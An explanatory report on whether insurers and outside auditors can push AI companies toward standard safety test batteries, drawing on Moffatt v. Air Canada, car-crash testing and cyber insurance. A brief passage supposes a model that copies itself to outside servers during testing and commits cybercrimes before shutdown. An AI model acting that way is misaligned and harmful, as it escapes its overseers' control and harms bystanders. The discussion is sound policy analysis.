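# Insurers and outside auditors as a force for standard AI safety tests

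## Who asks for proof that an AI system is safe

AI assurance means checking whether an AI system behaves as the people who build or use it claim, and giving outsiders a reason to believe the result. AI companies do much of this checking themselves. When outsiders do it, it is called third-party assurance. Much of the demand for third-party assurance comes from organisations with money at stake, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover a system or a company deciding whether to buy it. These organisations could push AI companies towards common sets of safety tests, or they could accept much less. Many of the people who argue about this sell insurance, audits or certificates, so they have a financial interest in the outcome.

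### A false promise and a claim

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It linked to a page with Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused the refund, and when Moffatt brought a small claim, it argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

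Moffatt involved one customer and a small sum. Suppose an airline runs its customer-service agent on another firm's language model, and the agent makes the same false promise to 10,000 people before anyone notices. At the same damages per person, the total would be about $6.5 million. The firm that built the model is the developer, and the airline that uses it to serve customers is the deployer.

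The airline will probably have a legal duty to pay for harm caused by the model's errors, even though it did not build the model and mostly cannot inspect it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if someone else designed it. They can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and a business that never checks how its supplier trained the agent may itself break the law. Developers' contracts also usually include liability waivers, which leave the loss with whichever business serves the customer, according to *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a study for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

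The airline can pass some of that cost to an insurer. It pays a premium for the cover, and the insurer pays claims up to a policy limit. First, the insurer underwrites the risk, which means deciding whether to cover the airline, at what price and on what conditions. The limit can be very low. In 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, that a general policy covering up to $5 million might cap AI liabilities at $25,000. Ignoring exchange rates, that money would run out on the thirty-ninth claim of Moffatt's size, with more than 9,900 claims left to pay.

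Specialist AI insurance can offer more than standard cover. Armilla, a start-up that sells AI insurance, developed a policy that several insurers in the Lloyd's of London market underwrite. According to the Financial Times, it pays damages and legal fees when a customer sues over an AI tool that underperforms. Michael Giuliano of the risk-solutions firm McGill and Partners told GARP, an association of risk professionals, that the policy resembles a performance guarantee. He contrasted it with a typical errors-and-omissions policy, which covers professional mistakes and requires the customer to sue the technology provider first.

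Armilla said its policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected. If the chatbot had answered five in a hundred refund questions wrong both in tests before launch and in actual use, then on a strict reading the insurer would owe nothing. Settling such a claim requires a record of the chatbot's performance measured beforehand. Insurance of this kind therefore creates demand for testing, but it doesn't ensure that policyholders use the same test.

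Insurance also creates two problems. Once the insurer bears the loss, the airline has less reason to pay staff to read the agent's transcripts, which economists call moral hazard. And if the insurer cannot tell careful airlines from careless ones, the airlines with the worst agents will be the keenest to buy, which is adverse selection. Jia and colleagues found a hint of adverse selection when they surveyed 600 people involved in corporate insurance decisions across six countries. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it, but interest was highest at firms that used the technology heavily or had already suffered severe failures. These percentages probably overstate demand, because the survey admitted only firms that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within three years, and saying that one would pay is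 not a commitment to buy. Jia and colleagues suggest addressing both problems with better information. An insurer can write model audits, third-party certification, reporting duties or limits on use into the policy.

### Who pays whom

Several more parties stand around the airline and its insurer. The table gives the usual arrangement, though contracts vary.

| Party | What it does in the example | Who pays it |
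|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds the model behind the agent | The deployer, in usage fees |
| Deployer | Runs the agent and answers for what it tells customers | Its own customers |
| Broker | Finds an insurer for the airline and negotiates terms | Usually the insurer, by commission out of the premium |
| Insurer | Pays claims up to the policy limit | The deployer, in premiums |
| Reinsurer | Insures the insurer against very large totals | The insurer, out of the premiums it collects |
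| Auditor | Examines the agent or the company against stated criteria | Usually the company under examination |
| Certifier | Declares that the agent or the company meets a named standard | The company that wants the certificate |
| Accreditor | Checks that auditors and certifiers are competent and independent | Usually the auditors and certifiers, in fees |

One firm can have more than one role. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and arranges insurance for them. Armilla designs insurance but relies on other firms to carry the risk. One of these is the Lloyd's underwriter Chaucer, with which Armilla announced its liability policy.

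When the airline claims, money flows back from reinsurer to insurer to airline to passenger. The developer generally doesn't contribute, because of the waiver. The auditor and the certifier aren't part of this chain. They collect a fee from the company they judge, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and keep it whether or not the agent later misleads anyone. They may lose their reputation or be sued over a bad enough mistake, but of the judges in the table, only the insurer routinely pays out when its judgement turns out wrong, and much of the hope people place in insurers rests on that difference.

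### Four things that people call an audit

A salesman who assures the airline that an agent "has an audit" could mean any of four things.

He could mean a test of behaviour, in which someone asks the agent 500 questions about refunds and marks the answers against the fare rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls any such measurement an evaluation. (Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes audits of AI developers, and two of his many co-authors work at AIUC.) The result describes how the agent answered those questions in the configuration tested. A change of model or instructions can make that result out of date within days.

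He could mean a review of the company's controls, in which a reviewer reads documents and logs and interviews staff to find out, for example, who updates the agent when the fare rules change and who reads the complaints. Moffatt first applied for the refund on 17 November 2022. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. A reviewer of controls would want to know what happened in those twelve weeks, which a tester could not learn just by questioning the chatbot.

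A certificate states an outside body's conclusion that a product or organisation meets a named standard, without showing the reader the evidence behind it. Its value depends on the standard, which may require tests, controls, or both. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, in a contribution to the study by Jia and colleagues, complained that measures of how well a company governs its AI, such as the international standard ISO 42001, were still evolving, and that no established certification system existed for AI itself.

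Last, an investigation after an incident tries to establish why the agent gave the answer it did. Brundage and colleagues want serious incidents to trigger a new review of this kind. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the public record includes the exact damages but doesn't explain the chatbot's answer. An underwriter pricing insurance for another airline's agent would find that explanation much more useful than the damages figure.

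In the stricter sense, an audit is an examination by an outside party against stated criteria. The evidence can come from tests or a review of controls, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose for developers use both.

### What makes a set of tests a battery

Suppose two vendors offer the airline an agent. One reports 97% accuracy on refund questions and the other 94%. If each vendor chose its own questions and marked its own answers, the airline has learned almost nothing about which agent to buy.

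An evaluation battery gives every system the same tasks and scores the answers by the same rule, so a difference in score reflects a difference between systems. The battery also needs a version number, because once developers know the tasks they can tune their systems to them, intentionally or not, and its maintainer then has to replace some. A 94 on the new version may be a better result than a 97 on the old one. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of overfitting among the threats to a valid test, and want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test materials without the auditor's consent. Insurers have funded similar work before. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites the crashworthiness ratings for cars, which insurers paid to develop after the Second World War. Cristian Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, though he did the underlying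 research before he joined.

This is harder with AI than with cars. The airline's agent combines a developer's model with the airline's own instructions and fare rules. A general set of tests for language models would not include a question about Air Canada's bereavement policy, so the model could score perfectly and the agent could still mislead Moffatt. A test written around that policy would catch the error, but nobody could use it to compare the airline's agent with a bank's. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system from one part of it. They add that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. An insurer would ideally have evidence about both the model and the deployed system, but a common set of tests is easy to imagine only for the model.

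Even for models, outside safety testing was not yet standardized at the end of 2025. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of the most capable systems mostly worked under custom, confidential contracts, and that their methods and effort varied widely.

### Who can ask, and what they can withhold

Plenty of organisations that build no AI can still demand evidence about it. What counts is what each can refuse.

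- Insurers can decline to cover a company, charge it more, or write an exclusion for AI into its policy. Some already scrutinise an applicant's AI systems and governance before they offer cover, according to Jia and colleagues. The trade association techUK, in *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), describes a loop in which good assurance lowers premiums and insurers' requirements bring about more assurance, but gives no premium figures to show that it is turning.
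- Reinsurers can refuse to share the risk. The insurer must then keep the whole of any loss, and will probably lower its limits or withdraw. Passengers and airlines never deal with reinsurers, yet a handful of them can change the terms for a whole market.
- Corporate customers can buy from someone else. Armilla, in *Protecting AI Pioneers*, suggests that procurement teams now ask vendors whether they hold insurance that names AI explicitly, though this comes from the marketing page of a company that sells such insurance. Governments are large customers too, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits before they buy AI for health or defence.
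- Investors can hold back capital or make it conditional on an audit. They may be the only party on this list with a hold over a developer that sells nothing yet. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which has not prioritised deploying its systems to outside users at all.
- Lenders can make insurance a condition of a loan. Trout recalls how much force this had after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers who had lost $32.5 billion cut back their terrorism cover, and major construction projects stalled because bank loans often required it. The lender in such a case never examines the risk itself, so its demand is only as searching as the insurer's.
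- Health insurers that pay for medical AI can refuse to reimburse a hospital for using it. Their question differs from a liability insurer's. They want to know whether the tool helps patients enough to be worth its price, which takes clinical evidence, and a tool could pass that test and still fail dangerously in rare cases.

Except for the investor's, these levers mainly affect deployers, but the developer decides how the model behaves. The pressure reaches developers only if deployers prefer models that come with evidence of safety and are ready to drop those that don't. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen if it becomes clearer who bears the losses from AI and if audits give insurers useful information. Those conditions are demanding, and an airline with only three or four suitable models to choose from may not have much bargaining power.

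### Four positions

Opinion divides roughly four ways on whether this demand for proof will produce standard safety tests. Some expect insurers to bring them about, since an insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake. Trout comes close to this view, but thinks government will need to steer the market. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that liability insurers will set prices in a way that makes AI companies more careful. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on deep audits, in which outsiders see a developer's confidential information and judge the whole company, not just its models' scores. A fourth group thinks only law creates the demand, by requiring audits or settling who must pay for harm, because a developer whose customers bear the losses has little reason to volunteer. They disagree about whether insurers can price AI risk or will simply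 exclude it, who is making certificates spread, whether the tests cover the most important dangers, and whether anyone should trust an auditor paid by the company it judges.

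## The case that insurers will drive standard tests

Legal scholars made the case for relying on insurers before it was applied to AI companies. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that private insurers sometimes regulate safety better than government does because they are better at collecting the information that safety standards depend on. A condensed version of their paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that public regulators lack the incentive of performance pay. Anat Lior extended the idea to AI in *Insuring AI* (2021). She argues that insurance can also spur innovation because small companies struggle to spread their risks on their own.

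AIUC makes this case most confidently. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that insurers can do for AI what they once did for houses, electricity and cars. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC, which stands to profit if they are right.

### From accidents to test scores

Suppose an insurer covers two airlines whose AI customer-service agents each answer 100,000 refund questions a year. The first airline's agent makes a false promise once in 10,000 answers, and the second's does so once in 1,000. If every false promise costs what Air Canada had to pay Jake Moffatt, about $812, the insurer can expect to pay $8,120 a year for the first airline and $81,200 for the second.

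The argument starts with the insurer paying these claims. That alone does not give it a reason to prevent accidents, since without accidents nobody would need insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) summarises several reasons Ben-Shahar and Logue give for why an insurer would still want fewer accidents. Once the insurer has fixed a premium, it keeps whatever it does not pay out in claims. Lower losses also let it undercut its rivals, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the advice on preventing losses that comes with it.

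The insurer then has to tell the two airlines apart. If it can't, and charges both $50,000, the airline with the careful agent pays about six times its expected losses and may well leave. If it does, the insurer collects $50,000 from the other airline and pays out $81,200. This problem, called adverse selection, gives the insurer a commercial reason to want information about safety.

Past claims would eventually provide this information, but a new agent has none, and a change of model makes old claims a poor guide. So the insurer needs to run both agents through a set of tests in advance. It can then charge less for the agent that scores better. In this example the discount could reach $73,080 a year, which is also the most the careless airline would spend on a better agent to lower its premium.

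Insurers can do more than adjust premiums. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) sorts liability insurers' tools into seven categories. Trout's list includes deductibles, monitoring, refusing cover to companies that don't follow a safety code, and refusing to pay a customer who broke the policy's terms.

Each step is plausible, but together the steps lead only to a test that one insurer gives to its own customers. A rival could use a different test, and might prefer to keep it secret, since a good test helps an insurer pick the best customers. A test can become standard only if insurers share it or one insurer covers most of the market. Trout calls such cooperation between insurers "the exception, not the rule".

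Trout and colleagues think the process has already begun. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools, and they say that companies from OpenAI to Adobe were making similar promises within months. (Adobe's came first, in June 2023, according to a press report that Trout cites.) Smaller vendors bought insurance so that they could make equally credible promises, and their insurers can demand safeguards in return. This is decent evidence that business customers value promises backed by money, but weaker evidence that insurers will drive standard tests. A company can promise to pay without any common measure of how often its tool copies protected work, and Trout and colleagues mention no such measure.

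### Houses, wiring and cars

Trout and colleagues base much of their case on history. Their earliest example is the Philadelphia Contributionship, a mutual insurer (one owned by its policyholders) that Benjamin Franklin founded in 1752. Besides paying for fire damage, it encouraged people to build in brick, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. It also surveyed each house before setting a price, which was the closest it came to a test.

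Trout and colleagues conclude that Franklin solved the city's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives". But the city also had volunteer fire companies. Franklin had organised one in 1736, sixteen years before the mutual, and other Philadelphians soon formed their own. Trout and colleagues give no figures for fires before and after the mutual, so it is impossible to say how much of any improvement came from insurance and how much from the volunteers.

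Underwriters Laboratories (UL), founded in 1894, is a closer precedent for a test battery. Insurers funded it because electricity had brought new fire hazards that they didn't understand. UL researched those hazards, wrote standards for products such as light bulbs, and certified the products that passed. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that manufacturers now pay UL for its tests because their customers want safe products. Many local building codes also require electrical equipment to have a recognised laboratory's approval. Insurers started the tests, but buyers and lawmakers gave manufacturers much of the reason to take them, and engineers had to design products that could pass.

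Cars are the best-documented case. In 1959, insurance groups that represented about 80% of the American car insurance market set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Trout thinks the small number of founders mattered, because a few insurers can agree to fund research far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers can. Insurers are also more believable judges of a car than its manufacturer. The institute now runs the same crash tests on different models and publishes ratings that buyers can compare, so insurers did pay for a standard set of tests.

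The number of lives this saved is harder to estimate. Trout and colleagues write that the institute began nearly a decade before federal action and contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. But IIHS spent its first ten years mainly supporting other organisations' safety work, and became a research body only after Congress passed a federal vehicle-safety law in 1966. The federal government began publishing its own crash-test results in 1979, and the institute's crash-test ratings followed in 1995. Deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000, so more than four fifths of the fall came before the institute had done any research of its own.

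Insurers did help after that, partly by changing the law. They lobbied for compulsory airbags, and in 1983 the insurer State Farm won a Supreme Court case challenging the government's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts. There is also some evidence that the ratings are informative. Trout cites a study by Matthew Brumbelow of IIHS, who found that the institute's headlight ratings correlated with crash rates at night. This is only a correlation, and IIHS was assessing its own ratings. Some carmakers also responded to one of its crash tests by at first strengthening only the side of the car that the test struck.

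In all three cases the insurers acted together, through a mutual or a body that many of them funded, so none shows competing insurers arriving at a common test on their own. Car insurers also had customers who couldn't easily go without insurance, since nearly every American state requires car owners to insure against harm to others, as AI Frontiers points out.

### What insurance can correct

In a December 2025 paper, Trout asks when insurance reduces harm overall, despite moral hazard. (He states that AIUC did not fund the research.) He begins with an ideal world in which companies are rational and well informed, and courts make them pay for the harm they cause. Such companies would already take the right amount of care, and insurance could only make them less careful. So insurers can improve safety only where what Trout calls distortions have already pushed care below the right level.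 The larger the distortions, the more an insurer could improve safety, though it may still fail to.

In the textbook distortion, a company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay for all the harm it may cause and so has little reason to worry about the rest. Suppose a firm has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year and halves the chance would save society an expected $50 million a year, so the firm ought to install it. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. The safeguard would reduce that by $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the firm declines.

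Insurance can change this calculation. The table assumes that the insurer charges exactly the loss it expects to pay.

| Insurance | Yearly saving to the firm from the safeguard | Does the firm install it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | No |
| Full cover; the premium reflects the safeguard | $50 million | Yes |
| Full cover; the premium is the same either way | Nothing | No |
| $500 million of cover; the premium reflects the safeguard | $5.25 million | No |
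| $20 billion of cover; the premium reflects the safeguard | $15 million | No |

With full cover, the safeguard cuts the premium from $100 million to $50 million. With a $500 million limit, it cuts the premium from $500,000 to $250,000. The firm would still lose its own $10 billion in a disaster, so under that limit the safeguard is worth the same $5 million as before plus the $250,000. The firm would need $30 billion of cover before the safeguard paid for itself, and Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company.

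The example also assumes that the insurer can observe the safeguard and knows that it halves the risk. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has less reason to install the safeguard than an uninsured one, a problem known as moral hazard. A good test matters so much to the argument because the insurer cannot reward the safeguard without a way to see the difference it makes.

Real premiums would be much higher than the expected loss. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a frontier developer might cost 6% to 10% of the limit. At 10%, the $500 million policy would cost $50 million a year, and a 50% discount would save the firm $25 million, enough to justify the safeguard. But an insurer that charges a hundred times the expected loss presumably does so because it cannot estimate the risk, so it would be unlikely to know that the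 safeguard deserved a 50% discount.

The firm would also not choose to buy full cover, because it costs $100 million a year and spares the firm an expected loss of only $10 million. This is one reason Trout wants government to make some insurance compulsory.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion at large AI companies. He asked whether each could survive a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but several start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025 (and at $852 billion by March 2026, according to Reuters). Insurers could cover at most $20 billion, so Trout's finding shows that insurance would add little to what those four companies could already pay. A catastrophe could cost far more than that, and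 the finding doesn't show that they could pay for one.

Trout expects more from correcting other distortions, such as the race for market share. Safety research costs a lot up front and competitors can copy the results, so each company has a reason to let someone else do it. An insurer that covers several developers doesn't mind which of them wins, and it can require the same minimum precautions of all of them or fund the research itself. He admits that discounts alone would not be enough, because a fair premium leaves a developer with the same trade-off between safety and speed as before.

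A company has less to lose from a disaster if it expects the government to rescue it or look after its victims, another distortion, which economists call charity hazard. Insurance can move some of the cost back to the company, but Trout is tentative about how much, because the losses from a large enough disaster would exceed any policy's limit.

The last main problem is overconfidence. People tend to ignore very small chances of disaster, and founders of technology start-ups are known for their optimism. The company that builds the most powerful system fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Insurers estimate risk for a living, and regulators force them to consider rare events. European rules, for example, require them to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable risks with 99.5% confidence. Trout concedes that insurers have no more data on AI catastrophes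 than anyone else, but argues that they would at least be looking for the risks.

### Why harm to bystanders matters more

Trout expects insurers to do more about catastrophes that harm bystanders than about faulty products. When an AI product makes mistakes, its customers notice, complain and sometimes leave. A developer that stopped its models from making things up would win a great deal of business, so developers have a strong reason to try even without an insurer. The economic research that Trout reviews suggests that this is why liability has mixed effects on product safety. Insurance therefore adds little, apart from helping vendors prove their quality to business customers who struggle to judge it.

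Bystanders have no such influence. Trout imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims never bought the model, so they can't punish its developer by taking their business elsewhere and have to rely on the courts. Such accidents are also rare, so a developer can neglect the risk for years without losing a customer. AI Frontiers argues similarly that much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never agreed to it, and that customers' demand for safety is too weak to produce enough investment in it.

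The best evidence for this pattern comes from pollution. In the studies Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies pollute more. Insurance against rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, appears to have reduced them.

Trout has less evidence for AI. In one survey, 70% of machine-learning researchers said that safety research should have higher priority. When the question included biased decisions among its examples of safety research, about the same share wanted higher priority for it, but fewer answered "much more". Trout infers that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular, but this difference in answers is weak evidence for that. He also cites press reports that leading developers had rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or run them after release. Those reports are more direct evidence of how companies behave,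 although they don't show that an insurer would have stopped the developers.

This is a problem for AIUC's more optimistic case. The AI insurance on sale when Trout wrote covered small and medium-sized product accidents, where he expects insurers to improve safety least. He thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. An insurer has no financial reason to test for a risk it has excluded. Left to themselves, insurers would probably pay for tests of whether a model falsely promises refunds long before tests of whether it can escape its developer's control.

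### What decides whether insurers act

Even where insurance could do a lot of good, insurers may not make the effort, and much depends on the customer's size. Examining one large company costs less than examining thousands of small ones for the same total cover, and a large company can supply better information. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. In this respect, the few frontier developers are promising customers, unlike small businesses that use AI agents.

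Close monitoring can change the behaviour of even small customers if it is cheap enough. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30% safer. This is good evidence for the link between measurement and care. But an insurer can monitor a driver's braking every day, whereas a battery of tests measures an AI system only on the day of the test.

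Whether insurers reduce harm also depends on the kind of risk. A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by helping its customer avoid blame for it. If legal defense is cheaper than prevention, the insurer may choose legal defense, as critics say cyber insurers have done. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, because it leaves lawyers less to argue about. Insurers also struggle with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, because by then the premium can no longer influence whoever caused them.

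Insurers tend to price new but limited risks by selling small policies and learning from the claims. They can't learn about catastrophes this way, so they usually either leave the market or invest in modelling how a disaster would happen. Insurers that invest in modelling would create demand for tests of dangerous capabilities.

Trout also finds that specialist insurers and mutuals do better than general insurers with outside shareholders. A mutual's customers own it, so they gain directly when it prevents losses. American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist that covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on the findings. Yet it already insured nuclear operators when the reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979, and Trout concedes that this gives sceptics a point. After the accident, operators created a body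 to inspect one another's plants and a mutual whose premiums reflect those inspections. Trout sees this as a sign that mutuals work better.

Competition among insurers most directly affects whether they develop a common test, because it gives each insurer a reason to underinvest. If one insurer pays to develop a battery of tests and its customers become safer, a rival can offer those customers a lower premium without having paid for the tests. A single dominant insurer keeps more of the benefit, and the studies Trout cites, including one of housing insurance in Switzerland, suggest that monopolies spend more on prevention.

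A dominant insurer might also use its position to keep standards low. In negligence cases, courts usually judge a company against the normal practice of its industry. If one developer adopts a much stricter test, the others may look careless, and an insurer that covers all of them will have more claims to pay. Trout therefore expects a monopoly insurer in a negligence system to bring lagging developers up to the industry's current standard, but to have much less interest in research that would raise that standard.

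## The case that insurers will not drive them: lessons from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data theft. Officials hoped insurers would make companies' computers more secure. Insurers handled the claims, so they could learn which precautions worked and offer discounts to customers who took them. They also renewed their policies every year, while a new regulation could take many years to pass. Trout and his colleagues at AIUC now make much the same argument about AI.

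The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that it did little to improve security, and they expect no better from AI insurance. Daniel Schwarcz teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff works on cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They think AI insurers will set premiums mostly by a customer's size and industry. Premiums set this way can keep an insurer solvent, but they don't reward customers for safety.

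Schwarcz and another legal scholar, Kenneth Abraham, had already questioned insurers' power to regulate in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout credits them with examples of insurers that failed to cooperate, underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to hide information. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm. They disagree about how often, and the answer depends on what the insured company is compared with. Suppose a company has ten accidents a year without insurance. Once insured, it grows careless and has fourteen. The insurer then starts inspections, and the number falls to eleven. The insurer can fairly claim to have prevented three accidents, but the company still has one more than it had without insurance.

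### Prices that ignored security

Cyber insurance began mainly as coverage for the legal costs of data breaches. In 2002 California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen, and many of those people sued. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study, cited by Schwarcz and Wolff, put a company's average legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims. Insurers later added coverage for other risks, including ransomware, which locks a company's files until the company pays the attacker.

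Insurers knew little about these newer risks. The law generally didn't require companies to report ransomware attacks, and most kept quiet to protect their reputation and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far more than insurers had expected. Insurers responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums, according to *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025).

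Most insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge how secure a customer was. They asked, for example, whether the company encrypted its data and had a plan for responding to attacks. A company could truthfully say it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Since the answers revealed so little, most insurers based their prices on the customer's revenue and industry instead.

Suppose again that two airlines are the same size, but one airline's agent makes ten times as many false promises as the other's. An insurer that prices by size charges both the same, so the careless airline's premium wouldn't fall if it bought a better agent. The careful airline pays too much, but rival insurers can't tell it is careful either, so none offers it a lower price.

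Few insurers had the technical staff to inspect their customers' systems, and Schwarcz and Wolff report that brokers and customers pressed them to keep assessments light. An insurer that inspects thoroughly has to pay for the inspection and may lose the customer to a rival that only sends a form. Abraham and Schwarcz write in *Courting Disaster* (2021) that cyber insurers had long made up for their difficulties by keeping policy limits artificially low, and that competition was also making this harder.

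### The spread of multi-factor authentication

Insurers did become stricter after the ransomware losses. Their best-known demand was for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, more insurers began to require it after an attack in May 2021 shut down Colonial Pipeline, America's largest oil pipeline, for several days. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that most insurers required it by August 2022.

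Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making this kind of protection standard. That is plausible, but the attack on the pipeline must have frightened other companies too, and some would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway. The episode is better evidence that competing insurers can settle on the same requirement within a year or two. But customers could confirm they met this requirement by ticking a box, and insurers didn't agree on a test that would compare how well customers' defences worked.

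There is also little evidence that insurers' requirements reduced claims. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) calls the evidence that insurers improve security "quite limited". A good study would compare claims from companies that had a safeguard with claims from similar companies that didn't, after checking that the safeguard worked. Insurers' records often don't allow this comparison because they don't reliably show which safeguards were in place at the time of an attack.

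Insurers' data can make a security control look less or more useful than it is. Suppose 4% of companies without multi-factor authentication make a claim each year, and using it halves that to 2%. If a quarter of the companies that say they use it are wrong, 2.5% of that group will make a claim, and the data will understate the benefit. But companies that use it probably take other precautions too, which would make the benefit look larger than it is.

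Schwarcz and Wolff cite a figure about AI that shows how easily such data can mislead. In a 2025 IBM study, 97% of the companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI systems. Before treating this as a reason to require those controls, insurers would need to know how many companies without a breach also lacked them. If that share were also 97%, an underwriter couldn't use the figure to predict who is likely to make a claim.

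Some insurers changed their requirements without good data. One underwriter told Schwarcz and colleagues that the company overhauled its approach after heavy ransomware losses in 2020, but that the changes came "from my understanding and not from real data". The underwriter may well have guessed right, but officials in 2012 had hoped insurers would learn from their claims, and this insurer had relied mostly on judgement.

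### Why investigators stopped writing reports

An insurer should learn most from a breach that has just happened, but the first person to take charge is often a lawyer, whom the insurer may have recommended and may be paying. The lawyer hires a forensic firm to find out how the attackers got in. American law lets a company keep many communications with its lawyers from its opponents in court. This protection, called privilege, can extend to the forensic firm's findings if the firm is hired through a lawyer. If the lawyer doubts that a court will protect the findings, the safest course is to have no report.

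Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to discourage reports. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases produced a written report before a 2020 court ruling over a breach at the bank Capital One, and at most 25% did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

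When investigators did write reports, lawyers usually helped draft them. One lawyer's instructions included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a particular server vulnerable. Several lawyers said they would be unlikely to ask for a report if the company's security had been extremely poor. So even an insurer that could read every report would learn least about the companies with the worst security.

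Insurers almost never saw written findings. They usually got a phone call in which the lawyer answered factual questions, and one insurer compared the result to a game of telephone. Some underwriters wanted more, but insurers had two reasons not to insist. If a customer's victims used a report to win a lawsuit, the insurer would often have to pay. Several people also told Schwarcz and colleagues that an insurer might lose business if it demanded reports.

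This is a serious problem for the case in favour of insurers, which relies on their having to pay when things go wrong. The same incentive can lead an insurer to prefer that nobody records what went wrong. Better information would probably benefit the insurer over many years, but it might also benefit rivals, while the insurer alone would bear the extra cost of losing a lawsuit.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews don't show how common these practices were. Practices were also changing. One insurer had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report, and a foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it received a report.

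The payment card industry shows that a private body can insist on written findings. Companies that handle card data agree by contract that, after a breach, a certified firm will investigate and send its report to the industry's standards council. A shop that wants to take cards can't easily refuse, but an insurer has much less power over a customer who can buy the same cover elsewhere.

The same problem could arise with AI before any accident happens. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, a trade commentary, argues that companies won't share data about their AI systems if they fear someone could use it against them. Suppose an airline tests its customer-service agent and finds that it gets 5% of refund questions wrong. If the airline launches the agent anyway, a misled passenger's lawyer could use the test results against it. The airline could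 avoid this risk by fixing the agent or by not running the test at all. An insurer that wants a common set of tests would be asking its customers to create this kind of record.

### When an answer on a form cancels the policy

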